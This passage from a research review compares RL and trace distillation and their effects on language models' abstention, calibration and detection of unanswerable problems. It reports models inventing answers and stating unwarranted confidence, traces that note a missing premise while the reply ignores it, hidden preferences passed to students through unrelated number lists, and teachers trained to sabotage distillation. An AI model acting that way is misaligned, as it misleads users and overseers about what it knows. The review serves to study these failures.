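| Cold start, then RL | 4 | +1.8 | +2.8 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| RL only | 3 | −2.1 | −18.5 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Trace distillation | 5 | −2.6 | −4.0 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Two apparent conclusions do not carry over to abstention, namely that RL alone is the most harmful route and that a cold start followed by RL is safe.

Accuracy combines how often a model answers with how often its answers are right. A model that attempts 60% of questions and gets half of them right has an accuracy of 30%. If it starts attempting every question and gets a tenth of the additional ones right, its accuracy rises to 34%, but its wrong answers rise from 30% to 66% of all questions. Lost abstention can therefore look like an improvement when only accuracy is measured. In the binary-reward runs by Wei and colleagues, correct answers likewise rose slightly while wrong answers rose much more.

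DeepSeek-R1, for example, gained 4.7 points over V3 on SimpleQA, according to Yao and colleagues. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, R1 left 81 questions unattempted and V3 left 480. R1's additional attempts would have produced about 45 correct answers, or nearly 1 point of accuracy over the two question sets combined. Most of its gain must have another source, but readers could not have detected the lost abstentions from the accuracy figures alone.

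A fall in accuracy is just as ambiguous. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about fear, the RL-only model DeepMath-Zero repeated variations of one made-up line until it reached its length limit and gave no answer. Yao and colleagues found this kind of repetition in 15% of its wrong responses on TriviaQA and 18% on SimpleQA. These responses lower accuracy, but they are neither guesses nor deliberate abstentions. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model did the same in 18% of its wrong TriviaQA responses, so the problem isn't specific to RL.

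#### What the pairs compare

The favourable result for cold starts depends on weak pairings. Only one of the four models, GLM-4-Z1-32B, is compared with its own base model, and it gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA. R1 is compared with V3 instead of V3's base model, and GLM-4-Z1-9B with an instruct model, because the developer did not release the base. Qwen3-32B is compared with itself with reasoning switched off. The weights are identical, so this comparison measures the effect of reasoning before an answer, not the effect of training.

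The other two groups contain a better pair. DAPO-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B both started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model.

| Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base | 9.7% | 64.1% |
| After trace distillation | 7.4% | 63.0% |
| After RL only | 5.9% | 58.5% |

RL reduced accuracy more than distillation did on both sets. The training data is the most obvious alternative explanation for the difference. DeepSeek's samples, unlike DAPO's, included factual questions, which could have preserved factual accuracy regardless of the training method.

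How much training changes a model's weights seems to be a poor measure of the harm it does. Yao and colleagues tested whether the route that changes a model more also damages it more, by measuring how far training had moved each model's weights. RL had moved DeepMath-Zero's weights tens of times less than distillation had moved those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, yet DeepMath-Zero lost 20.1 points on TriviaQA and the distilled model lost 5.7. The comparison is imperfect because the two started from models of different sizes.

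The two studies agree more closely on calibration than on accuracy. Yao and colleagues measured confidence by how often ten answers to the same question agreed, rather than by the confidence the model stated. By this measure, calibration error on TriviaQA rose by 0.042 in DeepMath-Zero and by 0.015 in DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student, and fell by 0.026 in GLM-4-Z1-32B. Calibration was therefore worse after RL without fine-tuning on traces, but better in both studies when RL followed such fine-tuning. If this pattern holds more widely, the effect of RL depends on the model's earlier training, so no single figure can describe it. However, the evidence on RL alone comes from one model.

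### Differences other than the route

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed released models without controlling the training data, the number of updates or the training settings. In their survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to the 12 pairs. Data, reward and optimisation method change together, so a label such as "RL only" describes a whole training recipe rather than a single cause.

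The survey sets a stricter test. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability and ΔF the change in factual reliability after one specified intervention. A trade-off exists if

ΔR > δ₁ and ΔF < −δ₂

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the smallest changes that matter, chosen in advance. Both versions of the model must start from the same checkpoint and share every other training choice. Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources and found none that met the test. They are careful to add that this leaves the trade-off unresolved and does not show that reasoning training is harmless.

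In their view, the missing experiment would randomly assign different rewards to copies of one base model, keep the data, budget, optimiser and evaluation fixed, and repeat the training with several random seeds. It should count unnecessary abstentions as well as false answers. Wei and colleagues came fairly close for factual questions, but such an experiment compares one reward with another, not RL with distillation.

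Five differences get in the way of a ranking based on the existing studies:

- The starting checkpoints differ. DeepSeek's smaller Qwen students and the RL-only models began as base models, and QwQ's starting point is unconfirmed.
- The training data differ in both subject and amount. DeepSeek's students had 200,000 general samples in addition to their reasoning traces, while s1.1 had 1,000 samples in total and DAPO-Qwen-32B had only mathematics. The broader data may have made distillation look milder than RL.
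- The prompts differ. Zeng and colleagues asked for a best guess, and AbstentionBench inserted the words "Final Answer" before a reasoning model's reply. Both encourage an answer. Fan and colleagues used no system prompt.
- The models differ in scale. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and most of the others have between 7 and 70 billion. A larger model knows more, so its guesses are right more often and it has less reason to abstain on factual questions.
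- The token limits differ. AbstentionBench allowed about 4,000 tokens for reasoning and Zeng and colleagues allowed 32,000 for the whole response. A low limit can force a guess from a model that would have abstained later, or interrupt one that would have gone on to guess.

In all of these comparisons, distilled students abstain less than the instruct models they started from. s1.1 lost 28 points on each of two tests, the altered GSM8K problems and AbstentionBench. OpenThinker2-32B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama student lost over 90% of their abstentions on factual questions. Each student is the same size as its starting model, and the loss appears under three prompts and a wide range of token limits.

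RL also makes a model abstain less than it did before training. In the standard RL runs by Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost nearly three quarters of its abstentions on unanswerable word problems, while the distilled model s1.1 lost nearly two thirds on GSM8K. These losses are too close to rank the two methods, because one model is over four times the size of the other and Shi and colleagues counted only the words "I don't know" as abstention.

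The comparisons do not establish which route reduces abstention more. The remaining evidence hints that RL does: QwQ abstained least on all four test sets, and DAPO-Qwen-32B lost more accuracy than the distilled model from the same base. But in both cases, the model that did better was a DeepSeek student with broad training data. s1.1, which had no such data, was much closer to QwQ. On the altered GSM8K problems, the gap with QwQ was 14.5 points for DeepSeek's student and 5.9 for s1.1. On the mismatched word problems, it was 32 points for DeepSeek's student and less than 1 for s1.1. The breadth of the data could therefore explain much of distillation's apparent advantage.

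In the two models that allow a direct comparison, RL after distillation left one more question unattempted in one model and 13 fewer in the other, out of about 4,900. Adding RL to a distilled model is therefore unlikely to bring abstention back unless the RL rewards abstaining.

### Newer models and harder problems

All of these comparisons use models from 2025 or earlier. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 99 ill-posed problems in advanced mathematics. Mathematicians and students had submitted the problems for a benchmark, but the organisers rejected them because they contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. A model gets credit only for identifying the problem as flawed, not for merely refusing to answer, so the standard is about as strict as that of Fan and colleagues.

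The table gives average scores over three attempts for the open models and, for comparison, two closed ones.

| Model | Ill-posed problems diagnosed |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-thinking-2507 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% |

No model averaged above 50%. The benchmark can't measure how much abstention the models lost in training, because it tested every model with reasoning switched on and compared none with its starting checkpoint. Scores did vary widely among open reasoning models, with a gap of 47 points between GLM-5 and the large Qwen3 model, compared with 14.5 points between DeepSeek's student and QwQ on the altered GSM8K problems.

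The difference between distillation and RL probably doesn't explain that variation. Yao and colleagues list Qwen3 and GLM-Z1, an earlier reasoning model from GLM-5's developer, among the flagship models trained with a cold start followed by RL. If both developers kept to that approach, the open models with the highest and lowest scores were trained in broadly the same way. The choice of training problems, the rewards for abstaining and any later training for helpfulness would then matter more than the route.

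Qwen3's smaller models allow a rough comparison within one family. According to Yao and colleagues, those with fewer than 32 billion parameters are distilled, while Qwen3-32B had a cold start and RL. Son and colleagues report how many ill-posed problems each model diagnosed in at least one of three attempts: 5% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 21% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 28% for Qwen3-32B. The RL-trained model did best, the opposite of what QwQ's results suggest. But it is also the largest, and it diagnosed only seven more problems than the 14-billion-parameter model.

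Model size doesn't work as a general explanation either. Among the later "thinking" versions, a 4-billion-parameter model diagnosed 24% of the problems in at least one attempt, and the 235-billion-parameter model diagnosed 5%.

The amount of reasoning also affects the scores. When Son and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from medium to high, its success rate rose from 18.5% to 26.5% on hard but sound problems and fell from 60.6% to 52.5% on ill-posed ones. Raising the token limit from about 16,000 to 82,000 then increased the rates to 29.7% on sound problems and 55.6% on ill-posed ones. All these rates count a problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so a gap of several points between two models could come from different effort settings or token limits rather than from how they were trained.

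Models released with a checkpoint from each training stage, such as Tülu 3, avoid some of these difficulties. Olmo 3 Think belongs to a newer family of such models that also includes RL-only variants. Testing the whole family on ill-posed questions would compare both routes on related checkpoints with the same prompt and token limit, although their training data would still differ.

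## Whether students inherit the teacher's guessing or develop their own

On the altered GSM8K problems, s1.1 abstains almost exactly as often as DeepSeek-R1, whose traces it learned to imitate, and far less often than its own starting model. This match could mean that s1.1 learned to guess from R1, but a student can also start guessing without ever having seen its teacher do it. In that case, using a more cautious teacher would not prevent the guessing.

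A student may learn to guess in at least three ways. In *copying*, the training traces contain guesses, such as an invented sprint length, and the student learns to imitate them. With *one-sided data*, every training question has an answer and every trace reaches one, so the student learns to answer even questions that have no answer. This can happen even if the traces contain no guesses. With a *knowledge gap*, the teacher uses facts or skills that the student lacks, so the student learns to assert answers without them.

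| Prediction | Copying | One-sided data | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a teacher that abstains reliably | Student abstains too | None, if every training question has an answer | Helps only if the teacher also abstains where the student is ignorant |
| Student compared with teacher | Abstains at least as often | Can abstain less | Can abstain less |
| Student trained on its own traces | Keeps its old habits | Loses abstention if all the traces end in answers | Loses little |
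| Questions most affected | Those like the ones the teacher guessed on | Any kind | Facts the student does not know |

More than one explanation can hold for the same student.

### Answers the student could not have known

The knowledge-gap argument is older than reasoning models. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made it in a 2023 talk about reinforcement learning from human feedback. A training example might ask for the birth year of a minor novelist, which the person writing the answer knows but the model does not. Fine-tuning on that answer still makes the model more likely to state the year, so it learns to produce a plausible year when it doesn't know the real one. If the writer answered "I don't know" instead, a model that does know the year would learn to withhold it. The writer can't see what the model knows, and so can't reliably avoid both mistakes.

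Schulman proposed RL as the remedy, because the model then answers from its own knowledge and the reward can penalise a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance. He attributed the guessing to imitation, whereas others attribute lost abstention to RL. The two positions are compatible because a plain correctness reward, unlike the one Schulman had in mind, scores errors and abstentions the same.

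Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument with factual questions that a model had to answer from memory. They varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model did not already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the ones that matched its knowledge, but its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly with the number it learned. Unknown examples therefore do little harm until the model fits them.

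Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how a fine-tuned model responds to questions it can't answer. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), they found that it imitates the training data's responses to unknown examples. If those responses were confident answers, the model answers confidently, and by the same logic it should abstain if they were abstentions. This links the knowledge gap to one-sided data, because the student's behavior depends on how the training text responds to questions that this particular student finds unfamiliar.

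Trace distillation looks like an extreme case. R1 is far larger than DeepSeek's students and must have learned many facts that they had not, so their training data presumably included some factual answers they had not learned. The s1 questions may be worse, because Muennighoff and colleagues mostly picked problems that the student's starting checkpoint had failed and supplied a definite solution to each. If Kang and colleagues' result carries over from facts to problem-solving, s1.1 was trained almost entirely to answer confidently when it could not solve the problem.

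It is uncertain whether the teacher's knowledge carries over, because a student can learn a method from a trace more easily than an isolated fact. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tests this with tasks that require looking up numbers in several steps. A small student, Qwen3-4B, was trained on its own attempts, which a teacher scored. It reproduced the teacher's format without error, passing each result to the next step and ending with an answer tag, but most of the individual lookups were wrong, such as 0135 where the table had 8135. The student had learned to write a confident derivation without learning the facts it required. Training with a different loss, which pushes the student to cover everything to which the teacher assigns high probability, did teach it the missing entries, so the failure depends on the training method as well as on the gap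 between the teacher's knowledge and the student's.

A knowledge gap between teacher and student doesn't explain well why students stop abstaining when a question lacks a premise. When the James problem omits the sprint length, R1 doesn't know the length any better than the student does. If the knowledge gap were the cause, students would lose much of their abstention on obscure facts and little on faulty questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did lose far more abstention on SimpleQA than on AbstentionBench, but the SimpleQA prompt asks for a best guess, which could explain much of the difference. Something else must also have caused the student's loss on AbstentionBench, where most questions are faulty.

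### Fifty answers to unanswerable formulas

The most direct evidence for copying is a small experiment by Fan and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of R1's responses to their formulas with unassigned variables, then tested it on GSM8K problems with and without a missing premise. The student abstained less often than before when a premise was missing. Its responses also became much longer on both kinds of problem, and longest on the faulty ones, a difference the original model had not shown.

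The training set has only 50 examples, but R1's responses to these formulas average about 4,800 tokens, so the student trained on roughly 240,000 tokens of R1 reasoning about undefined symbols. R1 abstained on only 6% of the formulas, or 3 out of 50. If the training responses had the same rate, about 47 of them paired an unanswerable question with a response the judge counted as an answer. The imitation loss is then lowest when the student abstains on 6% of such questions.

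A knowledge gap between R1 and the student can't explain this result, because nobody knows the value of ln(a + b) when a and b are unassigned. The habit also spread from these plainly undefined formulas to GSM8K problems with one number removed, which read like normal questions.

The experiment shows that a student can copy guessing from a teacher, but not that this normally happens in distillation. Nearly all the problems in ordinary distillation have answers, so the traces contain few if any examples of R1 guessing at an unanswerable one. Nobody has counted the closest equivalents, which are small assumptions such as R1's decision about upper and lower case in the programming exercise.

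Two further runs would have made the result much more informative. The first would train the student on 50 equally long R1 responses to *answerable* problems. If abstention fell just as far, the long traces or their definite endings would be enough to explain the drop without copied guesses. The second would train the student on responses to the same formulas from a teacher that identifies the variables as undefined. If the student copies its teacher, abstention should then rise.

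Fan and colleagues favour the explanation that RL with too little control over length produces the long, indecisive traces, and distillation then passes them on to students. The 50-response run supports the second step but provides no evidence about the first, because R1 had already been through both fine-tuning and RL when it generated the responses.

### Habits that pass through unrelated text

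Copying might not even require visible guesses. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, summarise the experiment and repeat it with open models. It has four steps:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
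4. A student trains on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and then names its favourite animal.

A student trained on a teacher's lists of numbers sometimes answers "cat" far more often than before, although no training example mentions an animal. If a preference for cats can pass from teacher to student this way, a tendency to guess could conceivably pass through correct solutions to well-posed problems. The student could then still end up guessing even if a developer removed every visible guess from the teacher's traces.

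Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained the student with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to them, but not when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, the effect grew and then shrank as they increased the size of the correction. It also depended on the prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the wolf in 8.9% of its responses. After training with a medium-sized correction on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 50.4% of responses with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

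These conditions differ from ordinary trace distillation. The cat-loving teacher and its student are the same model with and without a system prompt, whereas R1 and its Qwen and Llama students come from different developers. Nief and colleagues' results also suggest that a student trained by updating all its weights would show none of the effect. Because of subliminal learning, clean-looking traces don't prove that nothing else can pass to a student. But these experiments are not evidence that R1's students acquired their guessing this way, and none of them measured abstention.

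### How far each student moved towards its teacher

If a student inherits its teacher's guessing, its abstention rate should end up somewhere between its starting model's and its teacher's. The position can be expressed as a share of the gap:

share closed = (start − student) / (start − teacher)

The share of the abstention gap closed is 0 if the student abstains as often as its starting model and 1 if it abstains as often as its teacher. Under simple inheritance, the student behaves like its teacher on a fraction w of the questions and like its starting model on the rest. Its abstention rate is then w × teacher + (1 − w) × start, so the share closed is w and can't exceed 1.

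Fan and colleagues do not report this ratio, but it can be calculated from their abstention rates, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting model and DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. The last column gives the highest possible share, which a student would reach by never abstaining.

| Test set | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | s1.1-32B | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 1.02 | 1.60 |
| Mismatched word problems | 0.71 | 2.95 | 7.02 |
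| Formulas | 0.05 | 0.68 | 1.16 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.33 |

The s1.1 column is the better test because that student started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and learned from traces by the released R1. On GSM8K, its result differs from its teacher's by about three problems out of 582. Taken alone, that would look like a clear case of inheritance.

On the 300 mismatched word problems, such as a story about cookies that ends with a question about pencils, s1.1 abstained far less often than its teacher, R1. The instruct model abstained on 295, R1 on 253 and s1.1 on only 171. The 27-point difference between s1.1 and R1 has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the two sets of responses are treated as independent, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The student can't have picked up its extra guessing from R1's behaviour on such questions, because R1 usually abstained.

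One-sided training data is a natural explanation for the overshoot. s1.1 was trained on R1's reasoning traces for competition-style problems with known answers, and none for mismatched problems, so in effect it applied R1's behavior on sound questions to faulty ones. Selecting problems that the starting model had failed could have added to the effect, for the reason Kang and colleagues' result suggests.

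Judging errors could also inflate the overshoot. The judge can miss an abstention when a long trace is cut off or repeats itself, and s1.1's responses to these problems average about 3,400 tokens, compared with 2,000 for R1. The judge would have to miss abstentions in more than a quarter of the responses to account for the whole overshoot.

On the formulas, s1.1 closed about two thirds of the gap between the instruct model and R1, abstaining on 9 of 50 compared with 22 for the instruct model and 3 for R1. On MATH it closed none of the gap, but this is weak evidence because the instruct model and R1 differ by only about six problems there. Still, if s1.1 had become a fixed mixture of the instruct model and R1, the share of the gap closed would be roughly the same on every test set, and it ranges from 0 to nearly 3.

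The figures in the DeepSeek student's column warrant more caution. This model started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, so the instruct model's abstention rate is only a proxy for the student's starting rate, and the ratio does not measure how much abstention distillation removed. R1's rate is also a proxy, because DeepSeek generated the student's traces with a checkpoint from before R1's final round of RL. On GSM8K, using the higher abstention rate in Fan and colleagues' chart would lower the share from 0.71 to 0.37.

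With those reservations, the DeepSeek student stayed between the instruct model and R1 on all four sets, as expected if students inherit the teacher's guessing. But it abstained on 21 of the 50 formulas, so it hardly resembles R1 there. Its broader training data may have preserved some of its willingness to abstain, or R1 may have become so unwilling to abstain on formulas only in its last round of RL, too late to affect the student.

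The same arithmetic is of little use for factual questions. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the share closed is between 0.98 and 1.00 for R1's students of 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that they inherited R1's guessing, because R1's abstention rate is so close to zero that even a student that answered everything would score at most 1.08. Copying, one-sided data and a knowledge gap would all predict a share of about 1 here.

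### Tracing sentences to their source

Abstention rates show where a student ends up but not how it got there. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a way to examine the traces themselves. They had distilled models solve problems, then gave each sentence of the trace to the teacher, the original student and the distilled student, and computed how probable each model found it in that context. Comparing the probabilities gives four types of sentence:

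- *Teacher* sentences are much more probable under the teacher than under the original student.
- *Student* sentences are much more probable under the original student than under the teacher.
- *Shared* sentences are about equally probable under all three models.
- *Boosted* sentences are about equally probable under the teacher and the original student, but distillation has changed their probability, usually upwards.

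Suppose the distilled student invents a sprint length, writing "Let's assume each sprint is 100 metres" with probability 0.6. If R1 assigns the sentence a probability of 0.5 and the original student assigns it 0.1, it counts as a teacher sentence, which would support copying. If both assign it 0.1, it counts as a boosted sentence. Distillation would then have strengthened a tendency the student already had, which fits one-sided data better than copying.

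Liu and colleagues analysed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and two other distilled models on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the traces on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the models analyse the question and plan what to do. A model could also first object to a missing premise there, so R1's way of opening a problem may affect abstention more than the number of teacher sentences suggests.

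The boosted sentences show that the choice between inherited and self-developed guessing is partly a false one, because distillation also brings out patterns the student already had. Some of these patterns do harm. In the two smaller models, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. But all the questions had answers, so the results don't show which type of sentence leads a student to answer despite a missing premise. Running the same analysis on Fan and colleagues' problems would be a fairly easy way to find out.

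### Does overconfidence pass from teacher to student?

More researchers have studied whether students inherit a teacher's confidence than whether they inherit its abstention. The two are related, since Kumaran (2026), cited by Xi, Zhang and colleagues, found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, trained small classifiers on the probabilities that a teacher model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assigned to multiple-choice options. On algebra word problems, the teacher's confidence averaged 74.5% and its accuracy was 44.7%. A student trained on those probabilities had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by about 30 points in the teacher and 21 in the student.

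Brown and Russell also trained a probe, a small network that reads the teacher's internal activations and predicts the right option. The probe was well calibrated, with 52% confidence and about 50% accuracy. A student trained on the probe's probabilities was overconfident by only 6 points, with 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, so changing the source of the probabilities removed most of the overconfidence. These students differ greatly from s1.1, since they have 86 million parameters and pick from a fixed list of options without writing any reasoning. The calibration analysis also doesn't include a student trained on the correct answers alone, which would show how much of the 21 points arises without an overconfident teacher.

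Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, come closer to trace distillation. They had the reasoning model Qwen3-14B answer TriviaQA questions and state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 100. They then changed only the confidence figures in the traces and fine-tuned the Qwen3-14B base model on 10,000 of the edited traces. In one trace, the model incorrectly names York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. A probe estimated a 66% chance that the answer was right, so they changed the stated confidence to 66.

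The table shows expected calibration error for different sources of confidence figures. The last two columns are averages over three sets of factual questions not used in training.

| Confidence figures in the traces | Error on TriviaQA | Error on other sets | Accuracy on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model, no retraining | 0.178 | 0.542 | 25.8% |
| The model's own figures, unchanged | 0.159 | 0.522 | 28.1% |
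| Share of sampled answers that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 27.8% |
| Probe's estimate | 0.024 | 0.113 | 27.9% |

The students are almost equally accurate, so they differ mainly in the confidence they state, which follows the figures each was trained on. The student trained on unchanged figures ended up nearly as overconfident as the model that wrote its traces. Its training run also lacked an extra weight on the confidence tokens, but removing that weight from the probe run raised that run's error on the other sets only from 0.113 to 0.129. A gap in knowledge is also an unlikely cause, because the student shares its pretraining with the model that wrote the traces. This student inherited its overconfidence from the text, and the overconfidence carried over to new sets of questions.

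The results also suggest a limit to what a student can inherit. Training on the share of sampled answers that were right produced a worse student than training on the probe's estimates, even though that share more accurately estimates the model's chances on a training question. Xi and colleagues suspect that the student can learn the probe's estimates because they reflect information in the model's own internal state, while anything else the share captures can only be memorised question by question. If so, a small student could easily learn a much larger teacher's confident tone but would have trouble learning when the teacher is unsure, because the teacher's doubts depend on what the teacher knows.

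Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, argue that good calibration need not survive distillation either. They consider a confidence estimate that is perfectly calibrated for the teacher and apply it to the student's work. The *calibration-transfer gap* is the largest difference, over all confidence levels c, between c and the student's actual success rate when the estimate equals c:

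gap = max over c of |student's success rate at confidence c − c|

Suppose the teacher succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which the estimate assigns 80%, while the student succeeds on only 50% of its tasks at that level. The gap is then at least 0.3, even though the teacher was not overconfident. Lin and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. The student's small errors add up and lead it into situations the teacher seldom meets, and the student also fails in situations the teacher would have handled. This applies the knowledge-gap explanation to confidence, and likewise implies that a student can be overconfident even if its teacher is honest. Their argument concerns agents that act over many steps, and they note that it is largely untested.

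Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), by contrast, hypothesise in *Distillation Traps and Guards* that some of the failures they observed arise because RL on correctness teaches the teacher to guess and distillation passes this overconfidence to the student. They cite Kalai and colleagues for the claim about RL. Their evidence is indirect. Among questions that students answered correctly before distillation but wrongly afterwards, they found fluent answers with false content, mostly on questions that require factual knowledge. They did not measure abstention or compare teachers with and without RL.

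Zhan and colleagues' main experiment shows that a student can fail badly even when its teacher does not. They used RL to make teachers hard to learn from, rewarding right answers together with text to which a smaller model assigns low probability. One such teacher, based on Gemma-3-12B, scored 79.1% on a set of common-sense questions, slightly more than before. Its student, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 68.9% to 27.6%. In many reasoning tasks, the students reached the right intermediate answer, began an unnecessary check and switched to a wrong one. When given the same partial traces to continue, the teachers kept the right answer 89 to 95% of the time.

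## Whether the models stop noticing the flaw or stop reporting it

The students that Zhan and colleagues studied often worked out the right answer and then abandoned it. A model can likewise abandon a correct judgement that a problem has no answer. On the James problem, it might note in its trace that the sprint length is missing and still answer 900 metres. Another model might give the same reply without ever registering the gap. That model is unable to detect the flaw, whereas the first lacks only the habit of reporting it.

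A model that still detects the flaw may need only a prompt or a small reward to report it, but one that no longer detects it would have to relearn detection by training on ill-posed problems. The two training routes could also damage the model differently. A correctness reward grades only the final answer, so it affects detection indirectly. Trace distillation could change detection more directly, because it trains the student on every sentence of the teacher's reasoning, including how the teacher reads the question. This is a rough expectation at best, since an RL update also changes the probability of every token in an attempt.

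### Doubt in the written trace

Fan and colleagues checked the traces of four reasoning models for doubt that the problem could be solved. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines, had GPT-4o judge each step three times, and took the majority verdict. The results below are for the GSM8K problems with a number removed.

| Model | Traces with doubt | Average step of first doubt | Average number of steps |
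|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.3% | 3.9 | 55 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.6% | 1.8 | 98 |
| s1.1-32B | 100% | 1.6 | 80 |

The four models abstained on only 10 to 25% of these problems, so most of their failures came after a remark that the problem might be unsolvable. DeepSeek's student is a partial exception, because it expressed no doubt in 16.7% of its traces. It failed to abstain on 75.4% of the problems, so even if every trace without doubt ended in failure, not noticing the flaw would explain less than a quarter of its failures. On the formulas with unassigned variables, all four models expressed doubt in every trace, including QwQ, which never abstained.

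Fan and colleagues did not run the same check on the original, sound problems, so these rates lack a control. A long trace gives the judge many chances to flag doubt wrongly. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 5% of steps, it would flag 98% of 80-step traces. But the first false alarm would come at around step 20 on average, much later than the first doubt did in any of the four models.

Fan and colleagues' word counts provide a partial control. s1.1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 0.3 times per step on sound problems and about 1.1 times per step on problems with a missing premise. The rate also rose in the other three models, so the reasoning of all four changes when a premise is missing.

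Kirichenko and colleagues also tested answerable questions. They normally judged only a model's final reply, but in one experiment they gave the judge the reasoning trace too. This raised the abstention rate and lowered precision for both s1.1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama student, which means that the traces also expressed doubt about questions that had answers. Precision fell most for s1.1, which was trained on traces full of self-correction. Its perfect score for suspicion may therefore partly reflect a tendency to express doubt whether or not a question has an answer.

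In one of s1.1's failures, the trace mentioned the flaw in the question but the reply did not. The multiple-choice question asked how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, with the rest of the problem removed. The trace said that the ladder's length was missing and that the user might have forgotten to include it. It then tried lengths of 5, 6 and 3√2 metres, and began working backwards from the answer options. It noted that one option, 6√2 metres per second, would be very fast, but the reply gave 6√2 as the answer.

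How closely a model's reply matches its reasoning trace may also depend on the training route. Yao and colleagues counted wrong answers to factual questions in which the reply did not match the reasoning. The rate was 4 to 5% for the RL-only model DeepMath-Zero, 1 to 2% for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, and 1% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had a cold start before RL. In one case, a distilled model tentatively named Freddie Keppard as the founder of a band in its trace, then named Fred Hager in its reply without hedging. With one model per route and such low rates, this is weak evidence that RL alone makes replies less likely to match the reasoning. Mismatches this rare also can't explain failures on most of a test set.

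### Reading the hidden states

A trace can express doubt out of habit, and a model can also register a flaw without writing about it. Researchers therefore look at the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. For a hidden state h, it calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model itself stays fixed while researchers fit w and b on examples labelled "answerable" and "unanswerable". They then test the probe on new problems. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random unanswerable example above a random answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

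A high probe score shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but the model does not necessarily use it to produce its reply. The probe could also be detecting something that merely accompanies unanswerable problems, such as odd wording.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, trained probes on five distilled models. They used 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems from SUM and recorded activations at 1,000 random tokens in each trace. To classify a new problem, they averaged the probe's estimates over the trace. The models had clear instructions to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if the problem lacked information.

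| Model | Probe AUROC, SUM | Abstained, SUM | Probe AUROC, UMWP | Abstained, UMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.88 | 17% | 0.87 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.91 | 21% | 0.93 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.91 | 37% | 0.93 | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.93 | 47% | 0.97 | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.94 | 54% | 0.97 | 82% |

The probe scores are similar across the models, while abstention on SUM varies threefold. The probes also did about as well on UMWP, which was not in their training data, so they can't have relied only on quirks in how o3-mini rewrote the SUM problems.

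On SUM, the distilled Llama made up an answer to 28% of the unanswerable problems and reached the limit of 10,000 tokens without answering another 55%. It often kept reformulating the problem even after writing in its trace that something was missing. On the simpler UMWP problems, 53% of responses were made-up answers and 16% ran out of tokens. A test that counts every response without an abstention as a guess would not distinguish between making up an answer and running out of tokens.

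Liu and colleagues also interrupted failed traces and asked for an immediate answer. More than half of the traces that had run out of tokens then produced a correct abstention. The models could often explain the flaw too, but the researchers had asked them why the problem was unanswerable, which told them that it was. The explanations show that a model can find a flaw once told there is one, which is easier than noticing it unprompted.

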